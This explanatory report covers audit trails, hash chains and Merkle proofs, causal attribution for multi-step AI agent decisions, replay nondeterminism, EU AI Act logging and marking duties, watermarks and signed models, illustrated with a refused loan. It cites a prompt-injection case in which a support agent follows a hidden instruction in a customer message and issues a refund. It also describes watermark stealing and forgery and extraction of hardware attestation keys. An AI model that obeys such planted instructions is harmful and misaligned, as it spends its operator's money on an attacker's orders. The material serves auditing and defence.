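A language model needs a longer record. If the bank used one to read payslips and fill in the income field, knowing the model's version would not be enough to reconstruct why it wrote "40". Besides the prompt template and settings, Ojewale and colleagues would log the documents the model could look up and its safety filters. Their trail also begins earlier, with the choice of base model, the training data and the test results. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) argues that systems that act in many steps need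 an even fuller record, including the random draws behind each step.

The trail gives human decisions their own entries, including approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements about compliance. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions. For the loan, an entry would show who set the pass mark at 620 and why. If the bank and the software company don't want to share their logs, each can publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few non-sensitive details, so that an auditor can connect the two logs.

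Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that this is feasible. For live requests, it stores hashes of the inputs and outputs, with an optional short preview. Hashing protects privacy, but nobody can rerun a request from its hash, so the bank would have to keep the contents elsewhere.

### How a hash chain and a Merkle tree reveal changes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a different one. The library uses SHA-256, a hash function for which no publicly known method can find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

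In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each new hash is 7 times the previous hash plus 3 times the score, cut to its last three digits. The chain starts from 100. The refused loan is entry 2, so its hash is 7 × 665 + 3 × 540 = 6275, which becomes 275. The last column shows what happens if the bank later changes the score from 540 to 500 to make the refusal look more clear-cut.

| Entry | Score | Original hash | Hash after the change |
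|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 655 | 665 | 665 |
| 2 | 540, changed to 500 | 275 | 155 |
| 3 | 610 | 755 | 915 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 155 for entry 2 but finds 275 in the log. If the bank also changes the 275 to 155, the mismatch moves to entry 3. The bank can avoid any mismatch by recalculating all the remaining hashes, which takes a computer very little time. Then only someone outside the bank who already holds the original final hash, 755, would notice the change.

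Outside copies are therefore essential if the bank itself is under suspicion. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and external timestamping services for stronger protection. They also say that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but a chain that has lost its last ten entries is still valid. The auditor needs an outside copy of the latest hash to catch this too.

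A Merkle tree lets someone prove that one entry belongs to a large log without revealing the rest. The bank hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value called the root remains. Publishing the root is a cryptographic commitment to the hidden entries, so anyone can detect a later substitution.

Take the three scores above and a fourth of 680, and combine each pair by multiplying the left value by 7, adding 3 times the right value and keeping the last three digits:

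- 655 and 540 give 205
- 610 and 680 give 310
- 205 and 310 give the root, 365

To prove that the 540 is in the log, the bank supplies the neighbouring 655 and the 310 from the other half. Anyone can then recalculate 205 and 365 and compare the 365 with the published root. If the bank had changed the score to 500, the root would be 525. This toy example reveals the neighbour's score, but a real tree hashes each entry first, preferably with a random number added, so that the proof reveals nothing useful about other applicants. With 10,000 entries, a proof in a tree of pairs needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256.

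*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) applies this to credit. For each decision, its system signs a packet that fixes the inputs, the prediction, an explanation, the policy version and a hash of the bank's declared view of which causes may lawfully affect a decision. The system collects the packets' hashes in a Merkle tree and links each signed root to the previous one.

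They tested a prototype on 10,000 synthetic applicants and report that a proof needs about three hashes. This seems to be the number of levels in the tree. Each branching point joins 32 values, so an ordinary proof would need up to 31 neighbouring hashes at each of three levels, or up to 93 in all. Their timings are also hard to reconcile. The single-thread figure for building packets implies about 82,000 a second, but the rate with 32 workers is only 4,120. Even the slower rate would be enough for most lenders.

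Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the issuer is honest, which is a more serious limitation for the applicant. Their design makes later tampering visible, but the bank writes the packets, so a dishonest bank can sign a false one.

### False entries and missing entries

If the clerk types 80 when the credit file shows 0, the chain will preserve the wrong number. The hash proves only that the entry hasn't changed since someone fixed its value. Brandes illustrates this with an invented record of a disputed decision that changes a dissenting vote to agreement and leaves out the doubts. It differs from the true version in 15 values but passes all four of the paper's automatic checks.

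Hashes do help against one kind of falsification. A practitioner in the survey that Brandes cited described colleagues changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. An auditor with an outside copy of the root hash from before the change would have caught it.

Omissions are harder to detect. An auditor can see from the event numbers that entry 3 is missing, but not that the bank scored an application on a separate machine without logging it. Brandes relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues, who showed that an auditor cannot establish that a record is complete if only the audited party writes it. The auditor therefore needs a count from another source, such as the credit agency, which records each enquiry by the bank. If the agency counts 1,000 enquiries for loan applications in January and the bank's log has 990 scored applications, the other ten enquiries need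 an explanation, which for some may be that the customer withdrew the application.

### What a decision record must preserve

An event log shows what the system did, but a person who wants to question the outcome needs more. Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites explain the decision, see the limits of what it means, work it out again, and challenge it. The ten questions that Brandes applied to the Digital Services Act database come from these uses. The table applies them to the loan and to the log entry above.

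| Question | Answer for the loan | In the log entry? |
|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The applicant claimed to qualify for a loan | Only through the application form |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Staff could have overridden the score | No |
| On what material did the bank decide? | The four inputs and their sources | Yes |
| Who or what decided? | The scoring system, under the bank's policy | Yes |
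| Under which rule, and how applied? | Version 3.2 and a pass mark of 620 | Yes |
| What resulted, and how long does it hold? | Refusal of this application | The result, but no duration |
| What does the result not establish? | That the applicant would fail to repay | No |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | That the inputs are correct and belong to the applicant | No |
| Can someone work it out again? | Yes, with the formula | The means, but no instructions |
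| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | At the bank's complaints desk, for example over a wrong input | No |

Brandes would not demand such a record for every event. An ordinary log is enough if an agreed rule settles the matter mechanically. But Brandes treats even a fixed rule's output as open to dispute if people can reasonably contest the rule or its exceptions. One could say that the refused loan, with a score of 540 against a pass mark of 620, was settled mechanically, but it seems closer to the second case because the bank chose the pass mark, staff can override it, and one of the inputs may be wrong.

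Adding fields to a form doesn't guarantee useful answers. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three invented records. The basic format check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions. Brandes designed both the format and the faults, so the counts don't measure how common such faults are in practice, but they do show that a record can pass the check and be nearly empty. In a sample of 25 real statements from online platforms, one had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

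A sufficient record can also describe a wrong decision. Suppose the log accurately showed that the score was 625, the pass mark was 620 and the decision was a refusal. A generic format check might accept this record, but anyone who applied the rule would see the mistake.

### A complaint in month eight

The bank refuses the loan on 10 January 2028. On 10 July it deletes the log entry. In September the applicant discovers the unreported card payment from the earlier example, which would have raised the score to the pass mark.

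The deletion might not have been lawful. Six months is only the minimum, and a bank that regularly receives complaints after eight months would struggle to justify six as an appropriate period. Financial services law may also require longer storage, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. This example assumes that the bank weighed all this correctly and was entitled to delete the entry.

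The formula is still available because the software company must keep its technical documentation for ten years. An authority can obtain the documentation and confirm that version 3.2 gives 540 for inputs of 40, 80, 2 and 3, but the documentation doesn't show that these were the applicant's inputs. The authority also has a right of access to the logs, but they no longer exist. The applicant has a good case, based on a card statement showing a balance of zero and a letter attributing the decision to card utilisation, but the bank can reply that it no longer knows what figure it used.

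Keeping the hash after deleting the entry doesn't solve this. The hash could verify a surviving copy of the entry, but it can't restore the contents. If it covers only the four inputs, it may even undermine the deletion, because an ordinary computer could quickly try every plausible combination until one matched. With income counted in whole thousands up to 200 thousand, utilisation up to 100 percent, up to 50 years of history and up to 20 enquiries, there are about 22 million combinations of whole numbers. Adding a long random number to the inputs before hashing, and deleting that number with the entry, prevents this, but then nobody can recover the 80.

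In the United States, the lender would have to keep the inputs and the letter for another 17 months. A European bank could provide much of the same benefit by sending the applicant a copy of the entry with the refusal, along with the random number and the 14 or so hashes that connect it to a published root. The bank could still delete its own copy in July. In September, the applicant could prove that the bank had recorded utilisation of 80 percent, and use the card statement to show that the figure was wrong.

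## Tracing a decision made by an AI agent

A scoring formula runs in one step, so one log entry can describe the whole calculation. An AI agent takes several steps, and might look up the applicant's card statements, call a scoring tool, read the result and then choose what to do next. Each choice can depend on everything that came before. This ordered sequence of model calls, retrievals and tool calls is the agent's trajectory.

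A log can list every step in the right order without showing which one caused the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and ends with a courteous message. The money leaves at the tool call, but the agent made the bad decision before that. An audit trail like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose would show who approved the agent and which version was live, but that wouldn't identify the step that caused the refund either.

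Another language model could read the log and identify the step at fault, but Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best such method was right only about 14 percent of the time. Mahale warns that this figure is an average over four test conditions, and newer models may well do better. Even so, the model's answer would still be a guess based on the log's text. Shah and Mahale both prefer to change a step, rerun the agent from there and see whether the outcome changes.

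### A loan agent in four steps

Mahale tests this idea on an artificial chain of four random steps. As a loan agent, the chain could work like this:

1. Greeting: the agent picks one of two greetings for its letter, which has no effect on the loan.
2. Retrieval: it opens one of two card statements with equal probability. The old one shows utilisation of 80 percent and the new one shows 0.
3. Note: it picks one of two layouts for its case note, which also has no effect.
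4. Entry: it types the utilisation into the scoring tool. It copies the figure correctly 90 percent of the time and otherwise enters the figure from the other statement.

With the applicant's other details unchanged, an entry of 80 gives a score of 540 and an entry of 0 gives 620, which is the pass mark. A fixed rule then compares the statement with the score. If both point to refusal, the bank refuses the loan and the outcome is 1. If both point to approval, the outcome is 0. If they disagree, a loan officer decides and the outcome is 0.5. The outcome is therefore y = 0.5r + 0.5e, where r is 1 if the agent opened the old statement and e is 1 if it entered 80.

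In the run under dispute, the agent opened the old statement, copied the 80 and refused the loan, so y = 1. To measure a step's effect, Mahale redraws the choice at that step, calculates the average outcome and subtracts the actual one. A negative effect means that redrawing the step would, on average, have moved the applicant towards approval. The size of the effect depends on how one treats the later steps:

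- For the marginal total effect, later steps choose again with fresh randomness.
- For the common-random-numbers total effect, later steps reuse their original random draws, so their choices change only if something they depend on has changed.
- For the direct effect, later steps keep the choices they actually made.

For the retrieval, the average outcome with fresh randomness is 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. With the original randomness, the agent again copies whichever figure it finds, so the outcome is 1 or 0 with equal probability and the effect is also −0.50. If the entry stays at 80, the outcome is 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75 and gives a direct effect of −0.25. The remaining −0.25 is the mediated effect, which occurs because the retrieval changes what the agent types later.

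| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Note | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Entry | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The greeting scores −0.50 in the first column because fresh randomness makes the agent choose a statement again, whatever greeting it picked. Mahale proves that the greeting and the retrieval have the same marginal effect on every run of this chain, so more simulations would never separate them. With the original randomness, the agent opens the same statement and types the same figure, so the greeting correctly scores 0.

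### Why a zero does not clear a step

The agent enters the wrong figure on one run in ten. Suppose it opens the old statement but types 0. The statement and the score conflict, so the outcome is 0.5 and the case goes to a loan officer.

Suppose we redraw the retrieval but keep the original randomness, including the typing error. If the agent opens the new statement, it types 80, so the statement and the score disagree again and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval has a total effect of zero, even though half of the outcome depends directly on it. Using fresh randomness also gives a total effect of zero, because the average outcome happens to be 0.5. Only the direct effect shows the retrieval's influence. If the entry stays at 0, the outcome averages 0.25, so the direct effect is −0.25.

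In Mahale's simulation of 20,000 runs, the reversal behind this cancellation occurred in 9.74 percent. The cancellation is exact only when the statement and the score carry equal weight, so exact zeros may be rare in real agents. But inexact cancellation can also mislead. If the statement counted for 40 percent and the score for 60 percent, the retrieval in the same faulty run would have a total effect of +0.10 and a direct effect of −0.20. An investigator who saw only the total would think the old statement had slightly helped the applicant.

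A step can also score zero because every redraw gives the same choice. If the agent always copied the figure correctly, each redraw of the entry would produce 80 again, and the effect would be zero even though the figure matters. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redraw changed the choice. If it never did, the step's effect has not been measured. A bank that reports a zero for the retrieval has not shown that the outdated statement was harmless.

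These results are exact for the artificial chain, but Mahale did not apply the measures to a working loan agent. Mahale specified an experiment to check whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight, such as the slowest or the wordiest, are the ones that cause decisions. The experiment has not been run because it needed a live regulated system, which Mahale didn't have. It is still unknown how often misleading zeros would occur in practice.

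### The last chance to change the outcome

Shah's method uses fresh randomness, which Shah recognised makes irrelevant early steps appear to have caused the outcome. The method corrects for this with a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. After that step, choosing again would no longer avert the bad outcome.

When Mahale applied this rule to the chain, it selected the entry in all 60 simulated runs. In 52 of them, the retrieval had the largest total effect with the original randomness. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the refusal became inevitable at the entry but the retrieval made the difference. The choice matters to the applicant because a bank that investigates only the entry will find that the agent copied the figure correctly, and may never notice that the statement was out of date.

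Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. If the agent opens an outdated statement and then skips a check of its date, getting either step right would have prevented the refusal. Testing the steps one at a time therefore gives each full responsibility, for a total of 200 percent. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over every possible order of adding the steps. The failure appears only once both mistakes have been added, and each mistake is the second one added in half of the orders, so each gets half the responsibility. In a test with two such steps and an irrelevant third, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

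Shah's validation also relies on artificial chains, and the demonstrations use mocked tools. Real tools are harder to test with, because rerunning a refund agent could send the customer a second refund. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several related methods, including CausalFlow, which replaces a step in a failed run with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds.

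### Why agents are hard to replay

All these methods involve rerunning the agent from partway through. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its "temperature" setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which a model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

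The cause was rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If it starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The text a loan agent produces can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

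With software that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. On a smaller model, the software raised the time for a test workload from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 percent. Exact repetition is therefore practical for many lenders, but only if they keep the same hardware and software.

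In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) showed how much a model's answers can depend on the inference engine, the program that runs the model. They changed only the engine, keeping the same model and hardware, setting the temperature to zero and sending one request at a time. One small model's score on a maths test varied by 16.6 percentage points between engines. With one engine, it answered 27 percent of the questions differently from the reference version.

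Repeated runs on a single setup usually differ less. *MemCode* (2026) reports a range of 0.84 percentage points over six runs, or 13 questions out of 1,540. That range is small for a benchmark, but an applicant's case might be among those that change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation is greatest for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which suggests that close decisions are the hardest to reproduce.

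An agent can also reach the same decision through a different sequence of tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on synthetic finance tasks. In one setup, the agent made the same decision in all three runs for 84 percent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26 percent. Given a record with a negative price, it quarantined the record all three times but only once called the tool for alerting a human.

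*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 at a temperature of 1.0, which makes output more random, and found the opposite pattern. The order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, while the values that agents passed to the tools scored 0.69. These differences in values did not predict mistakes, but many were harmless variations in wording. A loan agent that chooses the right tool but enters 0.8 instead of 80 still makes a serious error.

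An investigator can replay the model's recorded actions instead of asking it again, but this can also fail. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the code that an agent had written during 71 failed attempts at tasks in a simulated set of apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and test result. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without this reset were only differences in the expiry times of login credentials. If printed output is ignored, the two methods differ by four cases instead of 26.

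Liu and Lu sent the same request for a password reset code to two replays that had passed every check. The resulting databases differed because the replays' random number generators had reached different positions. Agreement up to the disputed step therefore doesn't guarantee that a rerun from there will be a fair test.

Stored outputs can establish what the agent did in the case of the refused loan without rerunning the model. To find out what the agent would have done with the new statement, the bank has to run the model again, and some of the difference between the results may be noise. Mahale's safeguard is to replay the unchanged run first and ignore any effect smaller than the variation this produces. Shah's program reports how often the replayed actions match the original ones.

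### What the record would have to contain

Mahale turns these problems into twelve requirements at three levels. At the first level, someone can reconstruct the trajectory; at the second, they can rerun a step with a different choice; and at the third, the resulting claim about the cause should withstand a dispute. Mahale estimates the costs by reasoning, and no provider has yet tried to meet the requirements.

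| Level | Requirement | In the loan example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructable | R1. Order of steps, and whose output each one used | The entry used the retrieved statement | Low |
| | R2. Type of each step | Retrieval, tool call | Low |
| | R3. Inputs and outputs, or hashes with the contents still retrievable | The full card statement | Grows with use |
| | R4. The rule that produces the decision, with no model call in it | The comparison of statement and score | Low |
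| Replayable | R5. A key for every random draw | Run 7, step 4, repeat 1 | Free at design time, impossible to add later |
| | R6. The probabilities behind each model choice | 0.9 for entering 80, 0.1 for entering 0 | The highest |
| | R7. Versions of the model, software and hardware, and whether batch size matters | The inference engine and its version | Low |
| | R8. Whether each tool has side effects | Reading a statement has none; sending a letter does | Low |
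| | R9. Outside data, and when the agent read it | The credit file as it stood at 10:31 | Grows with use |
| Attributable | R10. Run records kept as long as the technical documentation | Ten years | A change of policy |
| | R11. One party responsible for the whole record, or an identifier that links the parts | Bank, software company and model host | Needs cooperation |
| | R12. Effects with plus or minus signs, and how often a ratio was undefined | Total −0.50, direct −0.25 | Low |

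The first level depends on the links between files as well as the files themselves. In an experiment for *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI auditor received the records of 44 decisions by a system that develops trading strategies. The replay succeeded for all 44 decisions when the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, and for none when the same files were left unorganised.

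Khatchadourian's data show why R4 is useful. When the program could not find a valid decision in the agent's answer, it filled in a default label, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. A bank using such a program might record a refusal that the agent never made.

R5 prevents an extra step in the rerun from shifting all the later random draws, but the same draw can still select a different word once the context has changed. Suppose the agent originally describes the card balance as "high", "moderate" or "low" with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the new statement changes these to 40, 30 and 30. If one random number selects from both lists in order, the two runs agree 80 percent of the time, while the best possible method gives 90 percent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the gap can be much larger. In one of Mahale's calculations, the runs agreed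 82 percent of the time under the best method and less than 1 percent with a shared random number. The best method needs both sets of probabilities, which is the reason for R6. An investigation can proceed without them, but its estimates of mediated effects are less precise.

R12 is included because a step's direct and indirect effects on a decision can oppose each other. A retrieved document might directly support approval but also cause a later check to raise an alarm. In one of Mahale's examples, the total effect of +0.30 combines a direct effect of −0.10 with an effect of +0.40 through a later step. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 would attribute 133 percent of the total effect to the later step.

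According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already reach the first level, but no provision of the AI Act requires the second. The Act requires a log of events and a general description of how a system's components fit together, but not a record of how the components influenced each other in a particular run. The draft European logging standard may come close to the first level because of how it defines traceability. R10 goes beyond the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. A bank that kept every applicant's full trajectory for ten years would have to justify this under the GDPR, and Mahale did not examine that conflict.

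The tracing standards that engineers use have similar gaps. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data that software records about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers much of R1 and R2, with labels for model calls, retrievals and tool calls. But recording prompts and messages is opt-in, so a bank that used the default fields would not satisfy R3. According to the conventions, requests with the same random seed are only "more likely to return same result".

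The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are also unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that it had made no official release there by 21 August. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists a unified trace format among the field's open problems. The agent's own account of its reasons can't make up for the lack of a standard format, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends treating such accounts as claims to test against the records.

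### The duty to investigate serious incidents

One provision of the AI Act, Article 73, does deal with the causes of serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems must report these incidents to the authorities. Under paragraph 6, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

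Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One outdated card statement would probably not qualify. But if the agent opened outdated statements more often for applicants with foreign names, the bank might be breaking discrimination law, and the software company would have to find out why the agent did this.

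It is debatable whether this duty already covers loan agents. Mahale reads Article 73 as in force since 2 August 2026, because the postponement did not apply to its chapter. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk were postponed to December 2027, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aims of reporting as early warning and clear accountability. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

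Article 73(6) does not specify any record for the investigation to use. If the software company has kept only the final decisions, it can count how many applicants with foreign names the agent refused, but it cannot tell whether the retrieval, the entry or the scoring formula was responsible. With a record that meets R1 to R9, it could rerun the disputed steps on a copy of the system without altering the original, provided it still has access to the same model. If another firm hosts the model and has withdrawn that version, the company can report which version the agent used but can no longer test it.

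## Proofs of where data, models and content came from

Even when a record is complete, an outsider has to trust whoever wrote it. The bank's log may name version 3.2, but the applicant cannot tell whether that version produced the score, which past loans the software company trained it on, or whether a language model wrote the refusal letter. Cryptographic methods can prove the answers to some of these questions without anyone having to trust the bank. The AI Act imposes three duties about origin, which only partly match what these methods can prove.

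### Three duties about origin

Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, providers must manage "data collection processes and the origin of data", including the original purpose of collecting any personal data. They must also manage preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

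Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must cover, where relevant, the provenance of the data sets and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. If the software company derived its formula only from data on borrowers over 30, the documentation should make this clear. Article 10 gives the applicant no right to see the documentation.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. In the Commission's template of July 2025, providers list the top 10 percent of the domain names they scraped, ranked by volume of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. This mostly helps copyright holders who want to know whether a model was trained on their work. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models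 have until August 2027 to comply. It doesn't cover the bank's scoring formula, which does only one job, but it would cover a language model that reads applicants' payslips.

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, whether or not the system is high-risk. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

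### What generative systems have to mark

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the marking duty. They exclude short sequences of numbers, so the score of 540 needs no mark. They also exclude an agent's intermediate reasoning and its web requests. The duty covers a refusal letter written by a language model. Some technical business documents are exempt, but only if they stay inside the company.

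A mark without a way to detect it does not satisfy the guidelines, but providers don't have to keep a full history of where the content came from and how it changed. A compliant mark on the letter could therefore show that AI generated it without identifying the model version, the prompt or the clerk who approved the letter.

Article 50(2) also requires the technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. *Transparency as Architecture* (March 2026) objected that none of these words had an operational definition. The July guidelines define them. For example, robustness means identifying content accurately after common alterations and deliberate attacks. But the definitions set no pass rate, so a provider whose watermark survives 70 percent of attacks still doesn't know whether that is enough.

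Providers can get more certainty by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, but doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, found the code adequate in July. Companies that choose another method have to show the authorities that it is adequate. The Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

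The code's requirements depend on the format:

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Image, audio or video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Yes | Yes, unless very short |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | No, because plain text can't carry it | Yes |
| Plain text of fewer than 200 tokens | No | No |

The code requires signed metadata if the bank sends a 150-token refusal as a PDF, but no machine-readable mark if a chatbot gives the same refusal in a chat window.

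Plain text also gets weaker protection in other ways. Providers may restrict its watermark detector to verified experts, such as researchers and authorities, because the results can be misleading. For most other content, providers must offer detection to everyone likely to see the content, usually free of charge. The law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the code's robustness measure does not apply to systems that need only one layer of marking.

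### Signed content records

The code doesn't name a technology for signed metadata. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for news media, considers C2PA the only one that qualifies. C2PA is an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. For the refusal letter, it would work like this:

1. The software that produces the letter calculates a hash of its contents.
2. It writes a list of statements, for example that a certain AI system generated the letter at 10:33.
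3. It signs the hash and the statements with a private key. A certificate connects the key to a company.
4. The reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature and certificate.

If the bank later changes "card utilisation" to "income" in the file, the hash no longer matches. A valid record proves only that the certificate holder signed these statements about this content. A company could sign a false claim that a person wrote the letter, and the signature would still be valid.

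The record is also easy to remove by taking a screenshot of the letter or copying its text into an email. The code requires signatories to try to preserve existing metadata and to forbid users from tampering with it, but users can still remove it in these ways. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive copying. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a well-known method for text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

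Suppose the letter has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green for each token. Without a watermark, the letter would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. A count of 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above that. With a threshold of four standard deviations, the detector flags the letter if it has at least 129 green tokens. About three in 100,000 unmarked texts of this length would reach that count by chance.

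Suppose a clerk rewrites the second half of the letter. The first half still has 70 green tokens, but the second has only about 50. The total of 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above average, so the detector finds no watermark. Lowering the threshold would catch this letter but would also flag more human writing. Even with a false-positive rate of three in 100,000, a service that checks ten million human texts a day would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

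A positive result shows only that the text has more green tokens than chance would plausibly produce. People can forge this statistical evidence, causing false positives that no choice of detection threshold prevents. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev spent less than $50 querying a watermarked model to learn its watermark pattern. They could then remove the watermark from text or forge it on their own text, with an average success rate above 80 percent.

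Ordinary rewriting is a less severe test of a watermark. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect theirs after people had paraphrased the text, but they needed 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and few refusal letters are that long.

Image watermarks have also done badly against determined attackers. The winners of a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024 removed 95.7 percent of the watermarks with little damage to the images. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested an attack on several published schemes, and afterward even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43 percent of images. Commercial watermarks may do better or worse than these academic ones. The code's combination of watermarks and signed metadata is sensible given these results, although an attacker who can defeat the watermark can usually delete the metadata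 too.

### Signed weights and attested hardware

Developers can sign a model much as they would a document. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a format for this in 2025. The software company hashes every file in the model and signs a list of the hashes. Before loading the model, the bank recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. If someone has changed the deduction per enquiry from 10 points to 12, the check fails.

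The signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these model files. It fits Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires measures, where appropriate, against tampering with training data and pre-trained components. But the bank could check the signed files and then run different ones.

Hardware attestation is meant to show what a computer loaded. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program and model as they load, then signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A remote checker compares the hash with the one the software company published. Strictly, the attestation shows that a chip certified by the manufacturer reported loading software with that hash.

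Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this merely moves the trust to the chip company. The checker relies on the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use. The method also works only on certain chips.

These worries are realistic. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from fully updated servers, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, but that requirement gives the loan applicant little protection, because the company that might cheat often owns the server. Still, attestation slows computers down far less than mathematical proofs do, and it works for large models.

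### Proofs about training data

The most direct way to check a claim about how a model was trained is to train it again. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues did this for a simple linear regression in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026). They saved the training and test data, the cleaning steps and the resulting formula, then followed the same steps in Excel and got the same regression line.

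Their full checklist for larger projects also includes who collected the data and when, who labelled it, the criteria for excluding records, and how the developers selected the features. A provider that kept all this would have much of what Article 10 and Annex IV require. An auditor could then refit the loan formula to the data and check that each year of history adds five points.

But the auditor would need thousands of borrowers' records. A large neural network is also much harder to retrain exactly, because of the same kinds of randomness and rounding that make agents hard to replay.

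With a Merkle tree, like the one for event logs, the company can prove whether a record is in its training data without handing over the data. Once it has published the root of a tree of its training records, it can prove that one borrower's record is in the tree. If the tree is sorted by borrower number, it can also prove that a record is absent. For example, if the records for borrowers 4411 and 4416 are next to each other, the tree has no record for borrower 4413.

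This proof shows only that a record is, or is not, in the data set with a given root. The company might have trained the model on entirely different data. A proof of training is meant to rule this out by showing that the weights result from a stated training procedure on the committed data.

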